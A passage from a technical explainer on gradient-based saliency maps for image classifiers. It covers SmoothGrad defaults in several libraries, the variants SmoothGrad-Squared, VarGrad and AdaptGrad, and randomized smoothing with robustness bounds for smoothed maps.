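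When comparing two maps, such as those for "dog" and "cat" in the same photograph, using the same noisy copies for both lets shared fluctuations cancel in the difference. If both gradients have a standard deviation of s = 3 and a correlation of 0.9 across copies, the difference after 50 copies has a standard error of 0.19, compared with 0.60 when the noise is drawn separately for each class.

### Defaults in software

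Many users never choose these settings and so rely on the defaults in their software library. The saliency library from PAIR, a Google research group, sets the noise to 15 per cent of the input's spread and uses 25 copies, as does MONAI, a library for medical images. Captum, which explains models built in PyTorch, uses a standard deviation of 1.0 and only 5 copies. Xplique's *VarGrad* page, for the variant that takes the variance of the gradients, lists a noise level of 0.2 and 50 copies. InterpretDL uses 0.1 and 50 copies. The *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad* page for tf-keras-vis lists a noise level of 0.20 but a default of zero copies, so users get a plain gradient map unless they set the number of copies.

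| Library | Default noise | Default copies | Detail that affects the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 15% of the input's spread | 25 | An option called "magnitude" is on |
| MONAI | 15% of the input's spread | 25 | The same option is on |
| Captum | 1.0 in input units | 5 | The user must scale the noise |
| Xplique (VarGrad) | 0.2 in input units | 50 | The user must scale the noise |
| InterpretDL | 0.1 | 50 | The gradient is that of the probability |
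| tf-keras-vis | 0.20 | 0 | No smoothing unless the user asks for it |

With s = 3, Captum's five copies leave a standard error of 1.34, about three times that of 50 copies. Its noise level of 1.0 is harder to judge because the code does not scale it to the range of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise level equals the whole range, and for an image whose brightness values are spread evenly, 63 per cent of the noisy values would fall outside that range. But many photograph classifiers take normalised inputs, which run from about −2.12 to 2.64. For these inputs, 1.0 is 21 per cent of the range, close to the 2017 advice.

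The opposite problem can arise with Xplique, whose default of 0.2 suits values from 0 to 1 but is only 4 per cent of the normalised range. The documentation tells users to adjust it, for example to 0.4 for inputs from −1 to 1. Readers of papers can misjudge noise levels in the same way. Bykov and colleagues used σ = 0.4758 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That is a tenth of the normalised range, though it looks like very heavy noise.

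Automatic scaling avoids this problem but makes the noise level depend on the image's range of values. MONAI's code sets σ to 0.15 times the difference between the largest and smallest values in each image. An image with values from 0 to 1 gets σ = 0.15, while a washed-out one with values from 0.4 to 0.6 gets σ = 0.03. The two maps then average gradients over regions of different sizes around the input, even though both use the same setting.

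MONAI's "magnitude" option, which is on by default, squares each gradient before adding it to the total, so the default map is not SmoothGrad's signed average. The code then takes the square root of the sum and divides by n, the number of copies. The result is the root-mean-square gradient divided by √n, so quadrupling n halves the raw values. Rescaling the heatmap hides this effect, but comparing raw values from runs with different n would be misleading.

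The 2017 advice has no direct equivalent for text. Words have no brightness, so Interpreto, a library for language models, adds the noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. These numbers have no fixed minimum and maximum, so a suitable noise level depends on how large they are in each model. An example in Interpreto's documentation uses 50 copies and a noise level of 0.01.

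### How far the noisy copies lie from the image

Noise of 15 per cent sounds like a small disturbance, and for a single pixel it is. For the image as a whole it is not, because every pixel changes at once. A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528 numbers. The length of a noise vector with standard deviation σ in each of them is close to σ√d, so for values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15 it is

0.15 × √150,528 ≈ 58

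Turning a single black pixel white moves the image a distance of only 1.7. Moving it a distance of 58 this way would require turning a black square of about 34 by 34 pixels white.

The noise's length also barely varies. Its standard deviation is about 0.1, so practically every copy lies between 57.8 and 58.6 from the original. The copies therefore form a thin shell around the image, with none close to it, although SmoothGrad is often described as averaging over the image's neighbourhood, which suggests that many would be. Any two copies are also about 82 apart.

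We cannot tell from distance alone whether the network still gives the same answer on the shell. Random noise pushes in all directions, so most of its effects on the score cancel. For a linear score with weight vector w, noise with σ = 0.15 typically changes the score by about 0.15‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A change of length 58 in the most damaging direction would shift the score by 58‖w‖, or 388 times as much. This is why a network can still recognise a photograph covered in static but misclassify one with a far smaller change chosen to mislead it.

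Whether a particular network's prediction survives the noise therefore needs to be measured. SmoothGrad already computes the class scores of every noisy copy, so a program can count how many copies keep the original prediction with almost no extra computation. If 48 of 50 do, the map describes how the score behaves around an image that the network still classifies the same way. If only 10 do, most of the gradients come from images that the network classifies differently. The average is still the gradient of the smoothed model, but it is doubtful as an explanation of why the network classified the clean image as it did.

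A network that saw noisy images in training should be more likely to make the same prediction on the noisy copies as on the original. That may partly explain why the maps in the 2017 paper were most coherent when noise was added both in training and at explanation time.

### The decision-boundary hypothesis

The usual noise level is higher than the original rationale for smoothing seems to require. If the gradients fluctuate under changes too small to see, noise too faint to see should average out many of the fluctuations, but the maps look best when the noise added to the input is plainly visible.

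Bykov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent significantly reduced classification accuracy, though they do not say by how much. They inferred that this noise is strong enough to carry copies across the decision boundary, the set of images on which two classes tie. They hypothesise that SmoothGrad works partly because it collects gradients from near this boundary, where the model's output changes most steeply.

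The argument is more convincing for probabilities than for logits. With two classes, let z be the difference between their logits and p the probability of the first class. Then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the gradient of the probability is

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary, where p = 0.5, and about 0.01 where p = 0.99. If the gradient of z is similar in both places, a copy at the boundary counts about 25 times as much in the average as one where p = 0.99. A few copies near the boundary could then dominate the map. The gradient of the logits has no such factor. In a linear model, for instance, it is the same everywhere. The hypothesis might therefore describe a map made with the default settings of InterpretDL, which differentiates the probability, better than one made from logits.

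The supporting evidence is indirect. It comes from NoiseGrad, a method designed using this idea, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image. The NoiseGrad paper recommends the noise level at which accuracy has lost 5 per cent of its margin over guessing. For a network with ten classes and an accuracy of 90 per cent, that means a fall to 86 per cent. In the paper's tests on the pasted digits, the maps generally located the digit better as the noise rose to about this level, and worse beyond it.

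The hypothesis predicts a rise followed by a fall, but so does a simpler account, in which moderate noise removes specks and strong noise stops the network from recognising the digit. A loss of 5 per cent also means that the noise leaves most answers unchanged, so for a typical image few of the noisy networks can have crossed the boundary, although others may have come close to it. A more direct test would average the gradients separately over the copies that keep their class with high confidence and the copies near the boundary. If the hypothesis is right, the map from the copies near the boundary should locate the object much better than the other map.

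### Values that no image can have

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can push pixel values outside their valid range. A black pixel has a 50 per cent chance of falling below the range. For a mid-grey pixel, the chance of leaving the range is only 1.2 per cent when σ is 20 per cent of the range. If an image's brightness values are spread evenly over the range, the share of noisy values that fall outside it is about 0.8σ/range, or 8 per cent when σ is 10 per cent of the range and 16 per cent when σ is 20 per cent.

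Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20 per cent noise and 50 copies per image, and found that 12.62 per cent of the pixel values were out of range. They also report that every image was affected, which is to be expected because an image with 150,528 values will almost always have at least one out of range.

They call the probability of leaving the range "inherent noise" and argue that it causes much of the speckle that remains after averaging. The probability describes the inputs, whereas speckle is a property of the map, so calling the probability noise assumes a link that has to be shown. A network can compute a score for a pixel darker than black, and if its gradient there is similar to the gradient inside the range, the map will be unaffected. The worry is still reasonable, because no training image contained such values and nothing in training controlled how the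 network responds to them. But if the training images were clean, the same is true of noise that stays within the range.

Clipping the noisy copies keeps their pixel values in the valid range but shifts their average. With σ = 0.15, a black pixel stays black in half the copies and becomes lighter in the other half, so its mean rises from 0 to 0.06. White pixels darken by the same amount, so the copies have less contrast on average than the original.

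Clipping also makes the result depend on whether the program computes the gradient through the clipping step. Take a linear score with weight w on a black pixel. If the program clips the copies first and then computes the gradient with respect to the clipped image, every copy gives w, so the average is w. If it computes the gradient through the clipping step, half the copies give zero, because clipping has fixed their value at the minimum and a small change to the original pixel doesn't affect it. The average is then w/2. This second version is the gradient of the average score over clipped copies, but it makes black and white pixels look half as important as grey ones with the same weight. Neither Captum nor the MONAI code clips, so both compute gradients at out-of-range values.

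### AdaptGrad

Zhou and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call AdaptGrad. It gives each pixel value its own noise level, in proportion to its distance from the nearer limit:

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here erfinv is the inverse of the error function, which converts probabilities into numbers of standard deviations, and c is a confidence level, set to 0.95 in the paper, which makes the denominator 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets σ = 0.22, a pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a black or white pixel gets no noise.

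The paper gives 1 − c, or 5 per cent, as the maximum chance of a pixel leaving the range, but the denominator in its formula limits the chance to 2.5 per cent for any pixel. For evenly spread brightness values, the authors calculate an average chance of 1.4 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for SmoothGrad.

Like SmoothGrad, AdaptGrad averages gradients over Gaussian noise, so its map for a given image is the gradient of a model smoothed by different amounts in different directions. But these amounts depend on the image, so the maps of two different images are gradients of different smoothed models. AdaptGrad also averages over large changes to grey areas and almost no change to black and white ones, although there is no reason to think that the network's fine fluctuations depend on brightness in this way.

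In the example images, AdaptGrad's maps show more detail than SmoothGrad's, even with only 10 copies. The numerical comparison uses sparseness, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the map's total. The three networks date from 2014 and 2015.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.542 | 0.533 | 0.561 |
| Inception v3 | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.562 |
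| ResNet50 | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.566 |

AdaptGrad scores highest on all three, but SmoothGrad scores below the plain gradient. Bykov and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad lowered sparseness, from 0.63 to 0.53 on their pasted digits. Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is rather than how free it is of noise, since SmoothGrad's maps look less noisy despite their lower scores. Zhou and colleagues themselves describe their measures as indirect.

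AdaptGrad also differs from SmoothGrad in two ways in this comparison, because it sends fewer values out of range and adds less noise overall. For evenly spread brightness values, its root-mean-square noise level is about 13 per cent of the range, while SmoothGrad ran at 20 per cent. Comparing AdaptGrad with SmoothGrad at 13 per cent would show how much of the gain comes from each difference.

AdaptGrad adds almost no noise to most pixels in images of handwritten digits, because those pixels are pure black or nearly pure white. It should therefore return something close to the plain gradient, and the MNIST results fit this. On a test of whether explanations stay the same when the data shift by a constant, the plain gradient scored 0.3483, AdaptGrad 0.3480 and SmoothGrad 0.3625. The AdaptGrad paper presents this as a check that the method passes, but any method that adds almost no noise to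 these images would pass it.

AdaptGrad also requires choosing a noise level, through c, which the AdaptGrad paper acknowledges is an empirical choice. A higher c keeps more copies in range but leaves more of the original fluctuation in the gradients. The paper also notes that setting the noise by the nearer limit ignores the room on the other side. A nearly black pixel could become much lighter and remain valid, but symmetric noise wide enough to reach those values would also make some copies darker than black.

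## Squaring and variance: SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of the noisy copies. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the same gradients. Both need the same amount of computation as SmoothGrad. Their heatmaps can look much like SmoothGrad's even where the values mean something quite different.

### How the three maps are related

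Write gᵢ for the gradient of the class score with respect to one input number in the i-th noisy copy, and ḡ for the average of the n gradients, which is SmoothGrad's entry for that input. The entries of the two variants are

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ²

VarGrad = (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

Multiplying out the square in VarGrad gives the mean of gᵢ², minus 2ḡ times the mean of gᵢ, plus ḡ². The mean of gᵢ is ḡ itself, so the last two terms add up to −ḡ². Rearranging,

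SmoothGrad-Squared = ḡ² + VarGrad

The mean of the squared gradients equals the square of the mean gradient plus the variance, for any network and any number of copies. Some programs divide the variance by n − 1 instead of n, but this multiplies every VarGrad entry by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels doesn't change.

The table shows three made-up pixels.

| Gradient across the noisy copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
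|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +3 and −3 equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 and 4 equally often | 3 | 10 | 1 |

Each method ranks the pixels differently. SmoothGrad ranks the pixel with gradients of 2 and 4 first and the ±3 pixel last, because the latter's gradients cancel out. SmoothGrad-Squared also ranks the pixel with gradients of 2 and 4 first, but the ±3 pixel is a close second. VarGrad ranks the ±3 pixel first and assigns zero to the pixel whose gradient is always 1, even though slightly increasing that pixel raises the score in every copy.

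The two variants agree when the gradients mostly cancel, since ḡ² is then small. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) thought this was usual, because for many images the mean gradient seemed much smaller than the mean squared gradient and the two kinds of map looked alike. But the mean gradient and the mean squared gradient have different units. Multiplying the class score by 10 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 100, so their relative size depends on an arbitrary scale. It is better to compare ḡ² with the variance, which scale the same way. If the mean gradient is a tenth of the standard deviation, ḡ² makes up about 1 per cent of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad the other 99.

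### Origins

VarGrad first appeared in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether explanation maps change when a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues included VarGrad among the methods they tested, introduced it as "a variance analog to SmoothGrad", and thanked Jaime Smith for the idea in the acknowledgements. They did not argue that a pixel with a variable gradient should be important. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the longer paper that superseded this one, repeats the definition in an appendix and cites Seo and colleagues for the theory.

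Hooker and colleagues call SmoothGrad-Squared an unpublished variant of SmoothGrad and note that it was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code. Snyk's *How to use the saliency.base.SaliencyMask function in saliency* reproduces the relevant lines from PAIR's library. This code computes a map for each noisy copy, squares it if the "magnitude" option is on, as it is by default, and averages the results.

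The library's own materials give users little warning. The notebook.community tutorial *Computing saliency masks with the PAIRML saliency library* calls the smoothing function without setting the option and labels the output a SmoothGrad mask. The PyPI package description, *Saliency methods for TensorFlow*, also attributes the output to "the SmoothGrad technique".

### Papers that say only "SmoothGrad"

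A researcher who follows that tutorial and cites the 2017 paper will compute a mean of squares but cite the formula for a signed average. For the three pixels above, the default code returns 1, 9 and 10, whereas the cited formula gives 1, 0 and 3. MONAI's SmoothGrad also squares the gradients by default. With 25 copies, it would return 0.20, 0.60 and 0.63 for these pixels, the same ranking as SmoothGrad-Squared. PAIR's code applies the same smoothing step to whichever explanation method the user chooses, so its smoothed Integrated Gradients map is also a mean of squares by default.

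The name SmoothGrad-Squared is ambiguous. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) cites Hooker and colleagues for it but defines it as the square of the finished SmoothGrad map, which would be 1, 0 and 9 for the three pixels. Squaring after averaging cannot recover gradients that have already cancelled, and it ranks pixels in the same order as the absolute value of SmoothGrad.

Readers can sometimes work out which version a paper used. Negative entries in a map rule out a mean of squares, but their absence doesn't identify the version, because many authors take absolute values before plotting. Published code identifies it if the code shows the option or the library version. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) avoids the ambiguity by listing the squared versions separately from SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

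Whether a paper uses the signed average or one of these variants can reverse its conclusion. In the remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and colleagues, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than a random ranking of pixels, but the signed average did not. A reported improvement of "SmoothGrad" over the plain gradient may therefore come from SmoothGrad-Squared.

### The second theorem of Seo and colleagues

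The 2018 paper that denied that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient also has a theorem about VarGrad. Seo and colleagues concluded from it that VarGrad is independent of the gradient of the score. The main step is short. When the noise is weak and the score is smooth, the gradient for input i in a noisy copy is approximately

Mᵢ(x + ε) ≈ Mᵢ(x) + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ εⱼ

Here Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the score with respect to inputs i and j, which is the rate at which the gradient for input i changes as input j changes. The term Mᵢ(x), the gradient at the original image, is the same in every copy and adds nothing to the variance. The noise values εⱼ are independent and each has variance σ², so their contributions add up:

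VarGradᵢ ≈ σ² Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

The second derivatives form a square table called the Hessian, and the sum is over the row for input i. For example, the score x₁² + 3x₁x₂ has gradient 2x₁ + 3x₂ for x₁ and 3x₁ for x₂, so the rows of its Hessian are (2, 3) and (3, 0). VarGrad is then 13σ² for x₁ and 9σ² for x₂ at every point, even though the gradient for x₁ goes from 0 at the origin to 500 at (100, 100).

Only one entry in each row describes how an input affects its own gradient. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the other 150,527 describe interactions with other inputs. A pixel can therefore have a high VarGrad even if the score is linear in that pixel, provided that the slope depends on the rest of the image.

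The independence result can also be proved without a series. Adding a linear function w · x to the score adds wᵢ to the gradient for input i in every noisy copy. This shifts the average by wᵢ but doesn't change the deviations from it, so VarGrad stays the same. The argument is exact for any noise level and also covers ReLU networks.

The later terms of the theorem are less reliable. The proof expands the variance of a sum but leaves out the covariances between terms such as ε and ε³, which matter from order σ⁴ onwards. Apart from the remainder, every term in the printed formula is zero or positive, so the predicted variance keeps growing with the noise. The leading term for the earlier ripple function, x + 0.05 sin(40x), is 6400σ² at x = π/80. This gives 0.16 at σ = 0.005, close to the true VarGrad of 0.154, but 64 at σ = 0.1, where the true value is 2.

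Seo and colleagues went further and wrote that VarGrad is not related to the gradient map. This doesn't follow, and their own setting, in which the score is a squashed logit, provides a counterexample. Suppose the logit is linear, z = w · x, and p(z) is the resulting probability. The gradient for input i is wᵢp′(z), so

VarGradᵢ = wᵢ² · Var(p′(z))

where the variance is over the noisy copies. That variance is the same for every input, so VarGrad ranks the inputs by the size of wᵢ, exactly as the plain gradient does. VarGrad ignores a constant added to the gradient, but the two maps can still be closely related.

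### Linear models and ReLU networks

The result is very different when the score is the linear logit. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* finds that, in this case, the gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weights w. The gradient is the same in every noisy copy, so its variance, which VarGrad returns, is zero. If a lender's scoring model is 5 × income − 0.1 × age, with both inputs on a comparable scale, SmoothGrad returns 5 and −0.1, and SmoothGrad-Squared returns 25 and 0.01. VarGrad returns 0 for both, even though income almost entirely determines the score.

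VarGrad therefore fails Han and colleagues' model-recovery requirement, and SmoothGrad-Squared recovers the sizes of the weights but not their signs. In practice, a program that rescales the VarGrad map to between 0 and 1 will either divide by zero or magnify rounding errors into a pattern.

In a ReLU network, all copies that land in the same linear region have the same gradient, so VarGrad comes entirely from copies that land in different regions. If a share p of the copies has gradient a and the rest has gradient b,

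VarGrad = p(1 − p)(a − b)²

For a single ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), the two gradients are 1 and 0. The table gives the three maps for noise of σ = 0.1.

| Input x | Copies above zero | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 31% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

VarGrad is highest when noise switches the unit on in half the copies. It falls to nearly zero once the unit is reliably on, where the input has its full effect on the score. As with SmoothGrad, Seo and colleagues' series leaves out the effect of the bend, so it predicts no variance for this unit.

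A one-layer network from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives a less obvious example. It moves a 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU to each output and sums the results. Adebayo and colleagues show that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. If the filter is an edge detector whose weights add up to zero, its outputs in a flat part of the image are close to zero, so even faint noise switches the ReLUs on and off and the gradient varies. At a strong edge, the gradient varies less because many outputs are too far from zero for the noise to switch their ReLUs. VarGrad's map for this network would therefore be brighter on a blank wall than along the outline of a person in front of it.

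Trained deep networks seem to behave differently. When Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared ranked highest for a ResNet-50, whole objects appeared to vanish, whereas the pixels ranked highest by other methods were more scattered over the image. They called this emergent behaviour and left the explanation to future work. The gradients in those networks apparently fluctuate most on the object, but this is an empirical finding that the definition of VarGrad does not guarantee.

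### What each variant can claim to measure

SmoothGrad-Squared measures how strongly the score reacts to a pixel, whether the score rises or falls. Changing pixel i in a noisy copy by a tiny amount δ changes the score by about gᵢδ, where gᵢ is the gradient for that pixel, so the mean squared change over the copies is about δ² times the pixel's SmoothGrad-Squared entry. The square root of the entry is the typical size of the gradient, in the same units.

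Squaring gives large gradients extra weight. An input whose gradient is 10 in one copy out of ten and 0 in the rest gets an entry of 10, slightly above the 9 for an input whose gradient is always 3. Such entries are hard to estimate from few copies. With 15 copies, the number Hooker and colleagues used, the large gradient has a 21 per cent chance of never appearing, which would make the entry 0.

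VarGrad has a clearer meaning as a measure of how far to trust SmoothGrad. Its square root is the s in SmoothGrad's standard error, s/√n. Added up over all inputs, VarGrad also limits how badly SmoothGrad's linear function can fit the model. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a standard result in probability, the variance of a function under Gaussian noise is at most σ² times its mean squared gradient length. Subtracting the best linear fit from the score leaves a function whose gradient averages zero, so

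mean squared error of the fit ≤ σ² Σᵢ VarGradᵢ

SmoothGrad cannot distinguish f(x) = x² at x = 0 from a flat function, but VarGrad returns 4σ² there. The bound on the fitting error is 4σ⁴, and the actual error is 2σ⁴.

On this reading, a bright pixel in a VarGrad map indicates that a single slope describes the model poorly there, which is not in itself evidence that the pixel matters. VarGrad measures the fluctuation that SmoothGrad averages away, although Sarpong and Commey list both as methods that smooth noise. For the earlier two-input score, x₁ + 0.05 sin(40x₁) + 0.05 sin(40x₂), with σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad singles out x₁. SmoothGrad-Squared gives 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, while VarGrad gives 2 for both, so the steady rise in x₁ does not appear in the VarGrad map.

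Both variants also lose the direction of the effect. A pixel whose gradient is always −5 gets the same value as one whose gradient is always +5, so the map can't show whether brightening the pixel would support or count against the class. In a two-class model, the probabilities of "benign" and "malignant" add up to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites and each variant produces identical maps for the two diagnoses. This may be acceptable for photographs, since Smilkov and colleagues also dropped the sign there, though only after averaging.

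Squaring also makes a map look cleaner. If one pixel's typical gradient is ten times another's, its squared value is a hundred times as large, and the weaker pixel is barely visible. Seo and colleagues described their VarGrad maps as particularly sparse, and some of that sparseness must come from the squaring. Taking the square root before plotting removes this effect without changing the ranking of the pixels.

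### Why neither is the gradient of the smoothed model

The score f(x) = −x shows that neither variant computes the gradient of the smoothed model. Averaging over noise leaves this function unchanged, so the smoothed model has a slope of −1. SmoothGrad returns −1, but SmoothGrad-Squared returns 1 and VarGrad returns 0.

SmoothGrad-Squared is not in general the gradient of any other function either. For the score x₁x₂, its entries are x₂² + σ² and x₁² + σ². In the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of the first entry with respect to x₂ equals the derivative of the second with respect to x₁. Here they are 2x₂ and 2x₁, which differ unless x₁ = x₂.

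The variants also lose SmoothGrad's property that models with nearly equal scores get nearly equal maps. For example, the scores of f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10000x) never differ by more than 0.001. At σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad returns 1 for both, but SmoothGrad-Squared returns 1 for f and 51 for g, and VarGrad returns 0 for f and 50 for g.

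## Randomized smoothing and the robustness of smoothed maps

Randomized smoothing makes predictions from the same kind of noisy copies that SmoothGrad uses for explanations. A sufficiently small change to the image provably cannot alter the prediction. Parts of the proof also apply to heatmaps and bound how much a smoothed map can change when someone tampers with the image.

### The majority vote and its certified radius

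Researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples, whose tiny alterations make a classifier err, and stronger attacks later defeated most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wanted a guarantee that no future attack could break. They start from any classifier f that returns a class and build a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f chooses most often under Gaussian noise:

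g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose f chooses class A for a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up for a share p_B. Then g also returns A for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

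This certified radius is small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 82 brightness levels out of 255 in a single colour value, or a fifth of a level in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image. The noise vectors have a length of about 97, roughly 300 times the radius.

The guarantee works because moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote shares cannot change much. In the worst case, f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, and A's share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.2 can reduce A's share from 90 to 68 per cent, and a shift of 0.32 can reduce it to 50. The guarantee assumes nothing about the network's design, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

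The procedure estimates the shares because they can't be computed exactly. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share, and it abstains if that bound is not above one half. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1 per cent. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. If all of the 50 copies usual in SmoothGrad agreed, the lower bound at this confidence would be 0.87 and the radius 1.13σ, compared with about 3.8σ for 100,000 unanimous copies.

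The vote is useful only if f classifies noisy images accurately, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with the same level of noise added. The table gives their 2019 results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Noise level σ | Correct on the unaltered image | Certified distance | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
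| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger certified distances but costs accuracy.

### Which model makes the predictions

Randomized smoothing uses the smoothed model to make predictions, whereas SmoothGrad uses it only to explain the predictions of the original network, which is usually trained without noise. SmoothGrad therefore does nothing to protect the original network. An attacker may flip the network's prediction by altering the input so slightly that the SmoothGrad map for either class hardly changes.

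If a deployed model averages a score over Gaussian noise, a SmoothGrad map that uses the same score and the same σ is exactly the gradient of that model, because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average. When the system uses one fixed set of noise draws for prediction and explanation, the match is exact for any number of copies. With fresh draws, it holds only in expectation.

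A majority vote does not meet these conditions. Suppose that class A's logit is 1 above class B's in two noisy copies and 5 below it in a third. A wins the vote by two to one, but B has the higher average logit. SmoothGrad on the logits would explain the average, although the system acts on the vote. A's vote share is the natural quantity to explain. Because each vote is a step function, SmoothGrad would give a blank map, but the gradient-free form still works.

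The certificate is in effect a limit on the length of a smoothed gradient. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved that if p(x) is the average over Gaussian noise of any quantity between 0 and 1, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. For A's share to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, Φ⁻¹ must drop from 1.28 to 0, which takes a distance of at least 1.28σ. With σ = 0.25, that distance is 0.32, which equals the certified radius.

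Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that the gradients of smoothed classifiers bring out features a person would associate with the class. When a smoothed classifier averages the underlying network's scores over noisy copies of the input, its plain gradient is that network's SmoothGrad map. Their finding therefore concerns training with noise and then averaging over noise, the combination that produced the most coherent maps in the 2017 paper. It is evidence that the maps look plausible to people, not that they are faithful to the network.

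### How far the expected map can move

The overlap argument also limits how much a SmoothGrad map can change. Suppose the gradient of the score f is never longer than L, and write m(x) for the expected map. Pick any direction u of length 1. The component of m(x) along u is the average of h(z) = u · ∇f(z) over noisy images z centred on x, and h(z) always lies between −L and L. Moving the image by δ shifts the cloud of noisy images but leaves the function h unchanged. With φ_x for the density of the cloud around x,

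u · (m(x + δ) − m(x)) = ∫ h(z) (φ_{x+δ}(z) − φ_x(z)) dz ≤ L ∫ |φ_{x+δ}(z) − φ_x(z)| dz

For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the last integral equals 2(2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1), which is at most √(2/π) · ‖δ‖/σ. Choosing u to point along the difference between the two maps gives

‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ √(2/π) · L‖δ‖/σ ≈ 0.8 L‖δ‖/σ

Doubling the noise level halves the limit. The constant cannot be smaller in general, because the smoothed slope of f(x) = L|x| rises at exactly this rate at x = 0. Without smoothing, the gradient jumps from −L to L there, so an arbitrarily small step can reverse it. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) proves a similar result, with a constant of 1 instead of 0.8, for a training loss averaged over noise in the network's weights.

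With σ = 0.15, an input change of length 0.1 can move the expected map by at most 0.53L, where L is the length of the longest gradient anywhere. This bound is weak where most of the noisy gradients cancel. The average there may be only 0.1L long, so the bound would allow a change more than five times as long as the map itself.

The bound is also weak for changes spread over the whole image. Shifting every colour value by one brightness level is practically invisible, but it moves a 224 by 224 image by a distance of 1.5. The bound for that distance is 8L, although two maps of length L or less can never differ by more than 2L. The bound is therefore useless for many changes a viewer would miss. Actual attacks may still change the map much less than the worst case.

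Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, assume instead that the model's output never exceeds F in absolute value, and show that the expected map then changes by at most 2F‖δ‖/σ². The assumption holds for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but not for the logits of a ReLU network, which in general have no such limit.

They also try to show that SmoothGrad has a smaller bound than the plain gradient once σ is large enough. The comparison relies on a theorem that limits how fast the plain gradient can change to a multiple of the model's steepest slope. The function |x| is a counterexample. Its slope always stays between −1 and 1, but it changes from −1 to 1 between x = −0.001 and x = 0.001, a rate of 1,000 per unit, and this rate grows without limit as the two points approach zero. The proof therefore fails for ReLU networks, but the error strengthens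 the case for smoothing because the plain gradient has no finite bound at such a jump.

### From the expected map to a computed one

All these bounds apply to the expected map, which a program can only estimate. With a single noisy copy, the estimate is the plain gradient at a nearby point, which can change as abruptly as any other gradient. A guarantee for a computed map must also account for sampling error.

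If no gradient is longer than L, the root-mean-square error of the whole map with n noisy copies is at most L/√n, or 0.14L for 50 copies, regardless of image size. When the original and altered images get separate noise draws, sampling error adds at most about 0.2L to the typical distance between their maps. This bound also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise. A program with a fixed random seed uses the same 50 noise vectors every time it starts, and an attacker who knows them can look for a change that works against those 50.

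A certificate has to allow for the worst entry in the map as well as the typical one. For maps whose entries lie between 0 and 1 in every copy, Levine and colleagues use the margin

c = √(ln(2d/(1 − p)) / 2n)

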